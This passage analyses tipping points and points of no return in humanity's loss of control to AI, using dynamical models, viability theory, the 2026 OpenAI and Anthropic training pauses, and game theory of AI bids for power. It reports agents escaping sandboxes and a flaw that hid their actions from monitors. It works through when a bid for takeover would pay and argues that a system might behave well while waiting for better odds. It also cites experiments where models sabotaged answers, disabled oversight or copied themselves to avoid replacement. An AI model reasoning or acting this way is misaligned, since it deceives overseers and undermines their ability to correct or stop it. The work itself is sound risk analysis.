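**A slow change in conditions.** This is the route in the table, where *a* rises until the current state disappears. In the climate, meltwater and rain could gradually dilute the North Atlantic until its circulation collapses. A hypothetical human-AI case is a tax authority whose AI auditors become slightly cheaper every year. For a decade, the authority gives the AI a few more cases each year and its human auditors handle the rest. Eventually the human auditors see too few cases to stay good at the job. The authority responds to their mistakes by sending more cases to the AI, which gives them even less practice. The fall in price that starts this loop is no larger than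 the earlier ones.

A **random shock** can also push the system over the ridge while conditions stay the same. Suppose an epidemic keeps most of a port's traffic controllers at home for three months, and an AI system runs the harbour. By the time the controllers recover, shipping companies have built their timetables around the AI's tighter schedules, which no human team can manage. The AI stays in charge, although it is no cheaper or better than it was before the epidemic.

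In the model, such a shock must move x by more than 1 when a is 0, but by only about 0.45 when a is 0.3. Slow pressure can therefore make a domain vulnerable long before it tips. An inquiry into the port might blame the epidemic, even though the same epidemic would have done no lasting harm ten years earlier.

**Change too fast to track.** A system may be able to adapt to a change that comes slowly but not to the same change when it comes quickly. Varying a between −0.385 and 0.385 can't produce this effect in the model, however fast it happens, so the model needs an adjustment. Suppose that each generation of AI requires more checking than the last if people are to stay in charge. Both stable states and the ridge between them then slide downwards together at some speed v. If y is the position of the balance relative to the moving ridge, it obeys

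dy/dt = y − y³ + v

This is the original equation with speed in place of pressure. People lag behind but keep up while v is below about 0.385. If v stays above that value, the ridge overtakes them, even though a human-led state existed at every moment.

In a last hypothetical case, a financial regulator can learn to check any new generation of AI trading systems, but it needs a year to do so. It keeps up if a new generation arrives every two years, but if one arrives every three months, it is always studying systems that traders have already replaced, and it begins to rely on reports that the newer systems write about themselves.

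Abrams and colleagues associate social systems mainly with this last route. Slowing AI development would help most directly here, since a slower pace could prevent tipping even if the eventual systems were just as capable. Of the routes, only the slow loss of stability gives the usual early warning signals.

Real domains have many pressures instead of the single number a, and the threshold for one depends on the others. Abrams and colleagues explain this with the Amazon, which people often say would collapse at 40% deforestation. Depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the forest might collapse after losing a fifth of its trees or survive losing half. This is also a reason to doubt any claim that people will lose power once AI systems make some fixed share of decisions. A hospital with well-trained staff and paper records might safely delegate 80% of its scheduling, while one without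 them might be unable to take the work back after delegating 30%.

### Whether the term does more harm than good

Kopp and colleagues think climate researchers should stop using tipping points as a unifying idea, partly because the label covers things with little in common, including ocean currents, the Amazon, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. Some don't fit the usual definitions. Summer sea ice in the Arctic was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature, but its area appears to shrink in proportion to warming and could recover. Kopp and colleagues add that evidence has cast doubt even on the original case of segregated neighbourhoods.

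They also object to the precision that the word "point" implies. A review put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4 and 8 degrees of warming, and in some climate models the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. The model of the port offers one possible explanation. If random shocks can push a system over a ridge, there may be conditions under which tipping becomes likely, but no exact value at which it must happen.

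Their last complaint is that the idea distracts from action. Governments tend to respond to visible disasters, and nobody can see a tipping point as it passes. Kopp told Grist that scientists will never announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing." People also confuse political targets with physical limits, as in the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point". If the world passes such a target and no catastrophe follows at once, some may stop believing scientists. Others may conclude it is too late to act, although every fraction of a degree still matters.

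Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist who did much to establish the term, rejects the criticism. In Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, he says the paper misrepresents efforts to clarify the concept and could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. He considers them well established in climate and social systems. Lenton and Abrams also co-authored the 2026 synthesis, which answers the complaint about precision. It concedes that single thresholds oversimplify, replaces them with thresholds that depend on several conditions at once, and argues that uncertainty about their location is a reason for caution.

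Lenton's reply is convincing that tipping points exist in lakes and ice sheets, but the term can still confuse people. Kopp and colleagues have the better case about the term, and its loose use in the AI debate of 2026 supports them. They recommend stating separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it amplifies itself and whether it is irreversible. Abrams and colleagues ask researchers to do much the same before using the term, so the two camps differ less in practice than their papers' titles suggest.

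The claim that the term distracts from action has less support. Kopp and colleagues offer much of it as hypotheses for others to test. They cite one experiment in which people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. Scientific American reports that Kopp and colleagues accept that the concept can still be useful in public messages if scientists are clearer about definitions and uncertainty.

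The warning against neglecting everything short of a threshold also applies to AI. A government that waited for proof that the balance of power was about to tip might ignore years of smaller losses. A benefits office that wrongly refuses people because its staff defer to software has harmed them, even if the arrangement could be reversed next year.

### Systems whose members can see the threshold coming

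Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping processes for sustainability*, regard people's capacity to plan and act on purpose as the most important difference between social and climatic tipping. People who read a report predicting a collapse, for instance, can decide to try to prevent it. Drawing on a workshop of 25 experts and a literature review, they also found that social tipping rarely depends on one measurable cause. Smoking, for example, became less acceptable through a mix of taxes, advertising, laws and changing manners. They therefore define social tipping without requiring a single driver or an exact threshold. Under their definition, a system is in a critical condition when a small change could lead to a large one through feedback and the spread of behaviour from person to person.

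The looser definition is realistic, but harder to test. Winkelmann and colleagues apply it to the school strikes for the climate that Greta Thunberg started in Sweden. In autumn 2018, about 5% of Germans named the environment as an important problem. A year later, between 40% and 60% did, and Germany introduced its first federal climate laws. After the pandemic arrived, the researchers could not say whether climate had lost its place on the political agenda. They sensibly called the case only a potential example of tipping, since a surge in concern may not last. The same caution applies to the sudden support for an AI slowdown in the summer of 2026.

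People who expect a dangerous threshold can reduce the pressure before they reach it, but foresight can also cause tipping. Van Nes and colleagues describe how the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008 led frightened banks to hoard cash, which spread the crisis to other parts of the economy. Each bank was protecting itself from a collapse it saw coming, and together they made the collapse worse. Managers who expect every rival to hand decisions to AI might likewise hand over their own early, to avoid being last.

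People can also respond after a threshold has passed. Winkelmann and colleagues note that people can create new feedbacks, which support the change or slow it down. This changes the model's equation. If the reinforcing term is multiplied by a number k, the right-hand side becomes kx − x³ + a. People can lower k deliberately, which a lake cannot do. With k at 1, the pressure has to fall below −0.385 before power returns to people. If a new law halved the feedback, for instance by requiring human auditors to handle enough cases to stay in practice, the pressure would have to fall only to about −0.136. With k at 0, there would be no hysteresis.

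A society may tip irreversibly even if its members can now change the rules, because they may lose that ability. Social scientists worry less about irreversibility, Milkoreit and colleagues report, because revolutions and changes of opinion can be reversed. But Milkoreit and colleagues also imagine a fishing village where the catch declines and the fishermen find other work. After some years the village has lost its knowledge of fishing and stopped investing in boats. The villagers could still vote to return to fishing, but they would lack the skills and boats to do it.

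Abrams and colleagues say that a tipped system won't return to its earlier state by itself, though outsiders may restore it. This distinction is clear for a lake, because the people who could clean it are not part of it. In a government, the minister who could reverse the delegation of decisions to AI is part of the system that may have tipped. Anyone who claims that the government has tipped must therefore specify which responses, by which people, they count as part of the system. If they count every physically possible response, almost nothing in human affairs has ever tipped. A more useful test is whether the change would survive the responses those people could realistically make with the staff, knowledge and authority they still have. Societies can tip by this test, but whether one has tipped always depends on what its people are able to do about the change.

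When they wrote in 2020, Winkelmann and colleagues could treat long-term strategic thinking as uniquely human. An AI agent that can plan might also recognise that a domain is close to tipping, and act to bring the threshold nearer or weaken the feedback that would restore human control.

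## Points of no return and the chance of recovery

People can lose the ability to prevent something well before it happens. A driver on ice may still be fifty metres from a wall when the brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied this idea to the loss of power in his essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*.

### Too late before AI holds power

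Kokotajlo thinks people planning careers around AI risk should set their deadline by when those working to reduce the risk will lose most of their ability to do so, rather than by the date of a takeover. That loss could happen years before AI systems command an army or govern anyone, and before familiar milestones such as world output doubling within four years. Someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years therefore can't count on nine years of useful work after a six-year doctorate. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made a similar point about existential risks. Ord would focus on the period when action can still help, and mentions climate change, where the damage arrives long after the emissions.

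Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late. In one, a developer has an agent more capable than any person and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align such a system. Other developers will soon finish their own agents, before anyone can persuade them of the danger, and release them misaligned. The only defence will be another misaligned agent. The conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo considers it already too late while the first agent is still isolated.

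In another example, the point of no return comes without a superhuman system. Weaker AI systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. The industry makes so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down or keep AI out of positions of power. A political movement to do either might have succeeded earlier, when it faced less opposition.

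In the last example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with the most money and data use it so effectively that public debate becomes hopelessly tribal, and no government or AI project will take the risk from AI seriously. The people who worry about AI might also fall out with each other, or get worse at working out what is true. The AI systems have almost no power of their own yet, but people have lost the ability to respond to the more capable systems that come next.

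These examples depend heavily on whose abilities count. The rival developers could all decide not to release their agents, so the situation is hopeless only for the worried people who can't persuade them. Kokotajlo says explicitly that his "we" means people working to reduce AI risk. That definition suits career advice, but it is too narrow for deciding whether humanity has lost power, because campaigners can fail to persuade a government that is still able to act.

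### Whether there is a point at all

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that he had treated a feature of people's plans as an event in the world. The commenter compared the problem to catching a falling ball in a net. The moment when it becomes too late depends on the strength of the net, so nobody can work out that moment first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. An AI takeover would be a physical event with a date, but the last chance to prevent it depends on what people could have tried.

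The critic also doubted that influence runs out at any identifiable moment. On a pessimistic view, most of it has already gone, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment. Another reader suggested 1837, because Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his computing engine.

Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this. In his essay he allows, though only at the end, that influence might fade over several years and may already have begun to. In his reply to the critic, he defined the point of no return as the time when people lose most of the influence they still have now, so by definition it can't already have passed.

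The reply works for someone choosing what to do next, but it makes the date depend on when the person asks. A campaigner who had great influence in 2015 and a little in 2026 would look for a different point in each year. A study that compares several possible futures needs a fixed date, and the critic's net suggests how to get one. Once someone specifies the outcome, the people and the actions open to them, there is a definite date after which it is too late, even if influence declines smoothly.

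### Systems that people do not want to turn off

A later essay by another writer proposes two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people no longer want to turn them off, because the economy, the armed forces or people's love lives have become entangled with them. The writer thinks the soft one is about as hard to recover from and quite likely to come first.

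One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed. Another offered OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o as a small test. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. The episode shows that users' attachment to a model can reverse a shutdown, but OpenAI could have ignored those users.

A more serious objection is that political will can come back. Governments that don't want to restrain AI this year may want to next year and change their minds again the year after, so a lack of will hardly seems to be a point of no return. The objector imagined a Chinese leader who decides that superintelligence has to be stopped and demands international negotiations, or voters who elect opponents of AI after mass unemployment, but admitted that elections might come too slowly. The essay's writer replied that the soft point means the loss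 of any independent will to govern, not a passing lack of interest.

That answer keeps the idea defensible but makes it hard to apply, since a year of indifference looks the same whether or not it is permanent. It would be more informative to check whether people could still form the will to act and put it into effect, by asking whether some voters get information from outside AI systems and whether officials could carry out a decision to use those systems less. In the summer of 2026 opinion changed within weeks, even though companies and ministries were using AI more than ever, so dependence had evidently not destroyed the will to act by then.

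### Recoverable states

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, makes the idea of recovery precise. It deals with systems that people can influence. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, write such a system as

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state of the system, u is the action people take, and f gives the resulting change. A policy specifies u at every moment, using only actions available to people.

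Let A be the set of acceptable states, for example those in which people decide most outcomes in some domain. Two further sets are needed:

- The viability kernel, Viab(A), contains every state from which some policy keeps the system in A for ever.
- The capture basin of a target set Z, written Capt(Z), contains every state from which some policy reaches Z in a finite time.

The set of recoverable states is then

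R = Capt(Viab(A))

A state is recoverable if people have some policy that leads from it to an acceptable state they can maintain. The point of no return is the moment the system leaves R, the set of recoverable states. No policy can bring it back afterwards, because any state from which a policy leads into R is itself in R.

To use this definition, one has to decide what belongs in u. If "people" means all of humanity, u includes the rival developers' choices, and Kokotajlo's first example is recoverable. The example becomes unrecoverable if "people" means only the worried campaigners, because the developers' choices are then outside their control and part of f. Political will raises the same problem. If it comes and goes for reasons nobody controls, it has to be part of the state x, and a year without it may still be recoverable.

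In the simple model of tipping, dx/dt = x − x³ + a, the chance of recovery depends heavily on which actions are available. Here x is the balance of power, which is negative while people decide most outcomes, and a is the pressure to delegate to AI. Suppose people can reduce this pressure, but tight budgets or foreign competitors prevent them from reducing it below some limit.

| Lowest pressure people can achieve | Recoverable states | When it becomes too late |
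|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | It already is |
| 0.3 | x below −0.34 | While people still decide most outcomes |
| 0 | x below 0 | Just as AI systems come to decide most outcomes |
| −0.3 | x below 0.34 | Some time after that |
| −0.4 | All | Never |

Kokotajlo's warning applies to a society that can't get the pressure below 0.3. In a society that could push it down to −0.3, by contrast, AI systems might decide most outcomes for a while and people could still take the decisions back. A point of no return can therefore come before or after power changes hands.

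Delay moves the point of no return earlier. If the pressure jumps to 0.4 while x is at −1, people who can cut it to 0.3 immediately have nearly 16 units of time to act before x reaches −0.34. But if the necessary law takes five units to pass, they have to start before time 11. At that time x is about −0.54 and hardly moving, so anyone watching the balance would see little reason to hurry.

### One river, several points of no return

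Some recoverable states can demand much more effort than others. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) compare humanity to the crew of a boat on a river. The sunny part of the river stands for acceptable states, and the dark part for the rest. The current carries the boat, and the crew can row against it except in the rapids. Heitzig, who later worked on the measure of human power with Potham, had the climate and other Earth systems in mind, but the paper's classification of states applies to anything people can partly control.

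| Region | What the crew can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Upstream | A place that stays sunny without any rowing |
| Downstream | A place where they can stay in the sun, but only by rowing |
| Eddies | Sun again and again, but never for good |
| Abysses | Some sun at most, before permanent darkness |
| Trenches | No sun at all |

A boat can move down this list but never up it, so each border is a point of no return for some goal. The set R consists of the upstream and downstream regions. A boat that left R for an eddy would be like a government that regained control of its AI systems after every scandal and then lost it again. Such a government would still reach an acceptable state now and then, so the definition of recovery has to include being able to keep that state.

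The border between upstream and downstream is easy to overlook because nobody loses power when they cross it. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world", where humanity controls every detail of nature. People can live well there forever, but they have altered the ecosystem so much that they can never stop managing it. Similarly, a society that could stay in charge of its AI systems only by constantly checking them would have lost the option of relaxing.

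Getting back to safety may also mean accepting something worse for a while. Heitzig and colleagues use the term "lake dilemma" for the choice between managing a system indefinitely to keep it in a good state and passing through a bad state to reach one that stays good without management. For example, a hospital might keep supervising its scheduling software year after year and risk disaster if the supervision ever lapsed, or it might endure a year of cancelled operations while its staff learned to work without the software. Kittel and colleagues add that in some lake dilemmas there is only a limited time to choose.

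Kittel and colleagues count a target as reachable if it can be reached in any finite time, so a government that could regain control in 300 years would still be in R. Studies of AI would need to add a deadline. The 2016 version requires a route to safety to survive small disturbances, so a rescue plan that works only if nothing goes wrong doesn't count. Both papers demonstrate their methods on models with very few variables, such as one that tracks atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Researchers can use the definitions to organise an argument about whether a government could recover, but they can't yet settle it by calculation.

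### Three dates

A loss of power can have three separate dates: when it became unavoidable, when power changed hands, and when people noticed.

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and human controllers can overrule it. Training a controller takes five years, only working controllers can teach the job, and the last of them must retire at the end of 2033. If no new class starts by the end of 2028, nobody will be able to overrule the system after 2033. In 2036, during a shortage, a minister orders the system to keep a steelworks running. The system cuts the steelworks off anyway, and she discovers that nobody can overrule it.

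The loss became unavoidable in 2028, power changed hands at the end of 2033, and the government noticed in 2036. Historians could find the last two dates in staff records and newspapers. The only event in 2028 was that a class didn't start, and to see why that mattered, historians would need to know how long training takes and who could have taught it. They might also disagree about the 2028 date, because the country may have had until 2033 if it could have hired controllers from abroad.

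How useful a warning is depends on where it falls among these dates. If the government had noticed the problem in 2027, it could have opened a class. If it had noticed in 2030, it could no longer have prevented the loss, but it would have had three years to prepare, perhaps by limiting what the system was allowed to disconnect. One reader of the essay on hard and soft points proposed that the real point of no return comes when even the people in charge can't find out that an AI system is misaligned, or can't act on what they find. That is right when discovery is the only obstacle, but the grid controllers might have known exactly what was wrong in 2030 and still have been too late to prevent the loss.

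### When rebuilding costs too much

A country in that position might try to recreate the profession from textbooks, at enormous expense. Hysteresis makes a shift hard to undo, and a government may also refuse to pay for the attempt. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, institutions can't rebuild human expertise through their normal processes, because the investment would have to compete with AI systems that already do the work well. People keep their votes and legal authority, but governments can't justify funding the expertise needed to make them effective.

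Suppose a tax authority needs £40 million to rebuild a team of human auditors, and ministers would pay up to £50 million. Then the AI auditors improve, and ministers decide a human team is worth only £30 million. The authority has crossed the threshold, even though rebuilding costs no more than before and no more staff have left. Sahoo therefore expects the threshold to depend on how fast AI improves, as well as on how much an institution has delegated and which levels of staff have lost their skills.

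Sahoo also tries to estimate when institutions would reach it. The main equation is

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

C is people's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly erosion from full delegation, at 8%. The yearly loss from disuse, α, is 9% and applies only in years when people don't exercise their capacity. With complete delegation and no practice, people lose 17% of their capacity a year, or half of it in less than four years. With half the decisions delegated and regular practice, they lose 4% a year, or half of it in about 17 years.

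With these central values, Sahoo estimates that the threshold is 15 to 20 years away. Slower rates of loss give 40 to 50 years, and faster ones give 8 to 12. Sahoo finds it somewhat reassuring that every version eventually reaches a threshold, but the equation guarantees this because it has no term for hiring or retraining. Capacity can only stay level or fall, so continuing delegation must eventually bring it below any threshold. Sahoo's simulation of far-reaching reforms shows capacity recovering, which the equation as printed can't produce.

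The historical check is also flawed, because it treats $150 billion of preventive spending in 2007 as about 86% of the US federal budget, which was trillions of dollars. Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are very uncertain and that the model leaves out sudden changes of regime. Given these problems, the dates are too unreliable to use.

The idea behind them is more useful, though the threshold isn't always a point of no return. Governments often pay after a disaster for things they refused to fund before it, so if the AI auditors wrongly bankrupted thousands of people, ministers might find £100 million within a week. Recovery that is unaffordable in an ordinary year becomes impossible once money can no longer buy what people need, for example when every teacher has retired. Sahoo suggests budgets for human expertise that ministers can't divert during a crisis, which would help before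 that stage by keeping the teachers in work.

### The training pauses of 2026

Recovery also requires that people can stop what they are doing, and in 2026 two leading AI companies showed that they could. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some research had resumed under stricter controls. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model that it feared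 might have critical hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

In three incidents disclosed on 30 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. Anthropic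 had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when training restarted.

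The pauses are good evidence that both companies were able and willing to interrupt valuable work in 2026, despite the cost. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as great. Neither company halted development altogether, and none of the pauses withdrew a product that customers already relied on. The pauses are therefore better evidence about the hard point of no return than about the soft one. Switching off an unreleased model is much easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and ministries use every day.

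These cases leave open whether every developer could stop. Each company acted alone, for weeks rather than years, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both had to worry about losing customers to a more capable rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The companies largely agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate the pace across laboratories and countries, and Anthropic wants a mechanism that outsiders can verify. These requests imply that no such mechanism exists yet.

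All the pauses came after AI agents had done something they shouldn't have. Pausing after a failure works as long as the first visible failure leaves time to respond. OpenAI's newer monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

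That procedure depends on the monitors detecting the activity. Before it restarted training in October, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

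The ability to pause could also weaken as companies delegate more of their security to AI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. In a few years, the people who order a pause may depend on AI systems to detect that one is needed, carry it out and confirm that it worked.

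## Sudden shifts and the point at which a bid for power would pay

An AI system that could defeat any attempt to pause it would not necessarily bid for power, because the bid would also have to be worth making. Much of the debate about sudden takeovers concerns whether AI could win. People can influence whether a bid is worthwhile, even if they can do little about how capable AI becomes.

### Advantage over whom, and for how long

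In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. KatjaGrace (2014) led an online discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence 7*, where readers applied it to historical cases and soon disagreed.

One reader gave the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others pointed out that disease had helped the Spanish and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. If so, it would need an advantage only over the people who still opposed it.

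Another example was the United States in 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. A sceptic doubted that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have found it hard. Similarly, a system far ahead of every other AI system might still be much weaker than the governments it would have to defeat.

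An advantage also has to last. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require safety from future attacks, which is much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy a rival. The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949. An AI system with a six-month lead would have to make its advantage permanent within that time.

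Secrecy may matter as much as strength. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2014 discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have fewer resources than the world's armed forces even if it became a thousand times as productive. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets by force than to let it rob them unpunished. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Developers' budgets have grown enormously since 2014, which weakens his argument about resources, but rivals who see an advantage coming can still prepare for it.

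### How good the odds must be

Suppose an AI system can either cooperate with people or make a bid for power. By the standard of its own goals, a successful bid is worth W, a failed one L and cooperation C. If the chance of success is p, the bid is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average, and it beats cooperation when

p > (C − L)/(W − L)

If a successful bid for power is worth 100 to the system (W), a failed bid 0 (L) and cooperation 60 (C), the system gains by trying once its chance of success exceeds 0.6. If people offer it more for cooperating, so that C rises to 90, it gains by trying only when that chance exceeds 0.9.

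| Value of cooperating, C | Value of failing, L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Above 0.6 |
| 90 | 0 | Above 0.9 |
| 60 | 40 | Above 0.33 |
| 60 | −100 | Above 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | Any chance at all |

More capability raises p, but the threshold depends on the three values. A system could become much more capable without reaching the point where a bid for power is worthwhile, if cooperation also became more rewarding. In the last row, the system expects people to delete it whether it cooperates or makes a bid and fails, so it has nothing to lose. Even a weak system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success would then gain by trying.

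The values also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the things that stop people exploiting a decisive advantage would not restrain an AI system. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing would hurt them more than winning would help. For such a person, C might be 90 when W is 100. For a system whose goal counts every additional computer equally, C would be 50 if cooperating let it keep half of what it could win, and it would take the same bet at any odds better than even. Bales's doubts about unlimited goals matter here because a system with modest goals might already get nearly everything it wants by cooperating.

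The formula assumes the choice is now or never. In practice, a system whose odds are improving may prefer to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 0.65 today and will be 0.95 next year, and there is a 0.9 chance that people won't have replaced it by then. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 95, or 85.5, compared with 65 for bidding now, so the system should stay quiet even though its odds have already passed the 0.6 threshold. People might see a year of good behaviour and conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

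### Why people might strike first

People face a similar choice. If they expect AI systems to grow stronger, they may do better to shut those systems down while they can. But a fight would harm both sides, so why wouldn't they reach a deal instead?

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examined why states go to war. He showed that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. For example, suppose war would destroy 20% of everything in dispute and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. They may have private information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make promises the other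 side can believe.

The lack of believable promises is called the commitment problem, and it is worst when power is shifting. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the side that is weak now but rising has to promise the stronger side enough to make peace worthwhile. Once the rising side is strong, it may break the promise, and it will if the shift is large and rapid enough. The stronger side foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

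A calculation with two equal periods shows how fast is too fast. Let everything that people and an AI system want be worth 1 in each period. If they fight now, people win with probability 0.8, and the winner controls everything in both periods. Fighting costs people 0.1 in each period, so they can expect

2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4

If people wait, the AI system can give them at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. Suppose it would win a fight in the second period with probability q. People could then expect 1 − q − 0.1, or 0.9 − q, from fighting, and the AI system has no reason to offer them more. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 − q, which is at least 1.4 only if q is at most 0.5.

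The AI system's chance of winning a fight today is 0.2. If people expect it to rise to 0.4, they should wait, but if they expect it to rise to 0.8, they should fight now. Yet both sides would do better with a fair deal than by fighting now. If people kept three-quarters of everything in each of the two periods, they would get 1.5 in total, compared with 1.4 from fighting now. The AI system would get 0.5, compared with 0.2 from fighting now if the fight cost it as much as it cost people. But in the second period, the deal would give the system only 0.25, while it could expect 0.7 from fighting. People know this, so they don't believe it will keep the deal.

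The cut-off of 0.5 depends on who has more bargaining power later. If people could make a final offer in the second period, they would only have to give the AI system q − 0.1, which is what it could expect from fighting. They would keep 1.1 − q, and waiting would make sense as long as q was no more than 0.7. In both cases, a slower rise in AI's strength gives people less reason to attack.

The problem can arise even when power isn't shifting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's finding that a large advantage from striking first has the same effect as a rapid shift, since a side that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent.

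### People and AI in a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) applies this theory to people and AI. It considers AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Weaker systems are easy to control, and far stronger ones might have nothing to fear from a fight.

Under today's law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system partly misaligned has good commercial reasons to replace or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the developer if the system resisted. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as attacks, because each would stop the system from pursuing its goals. They give these illustrative payoffs.

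| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI system face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI system attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for the AI system, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would each get 3,000 if both held back.

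The conclusion follows from payoffs that Salib and Goldstein assumed. They acknowledge that the situation might instead resemble a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, which is reasonable when testing a remedy but doesn't show that conflict is the likely outcome. There is little other work to check their model against, since almost nobody has formally modelled strategic interaction between people and advanced AI, according to *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum essay that builds on the model.

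### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations treat AI as a single actor. Salib and Goldstein defend this by suggesting that millions of copies of the first human-level system might share one goal and coordinate. But if several systems had different goals, any one of them would have to defeat people and then hold off the others. A system with a 0.7 chance against people and an even chance against its rivals would have only a 0.35 chance overall. That would deter most bids, unless the systems agreed to share what they won.

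People don't act as a single group. A company that shuts down a misaligned system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore provoke a conflict that humanity as a whole would be better off avoiding.

**Stable goals** are another assumption, since C, L and W have no fixed values for a system whose aims change from one task to the next. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, or tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server. This is evidence that a model can protect a goal during a task, but a patient bid for power would need a goal that lasted for months and survived retraining. Unstable goals wouldn't always make people safer, because a system that expected its successor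 to have different goals would have less reason to wait for better odds.

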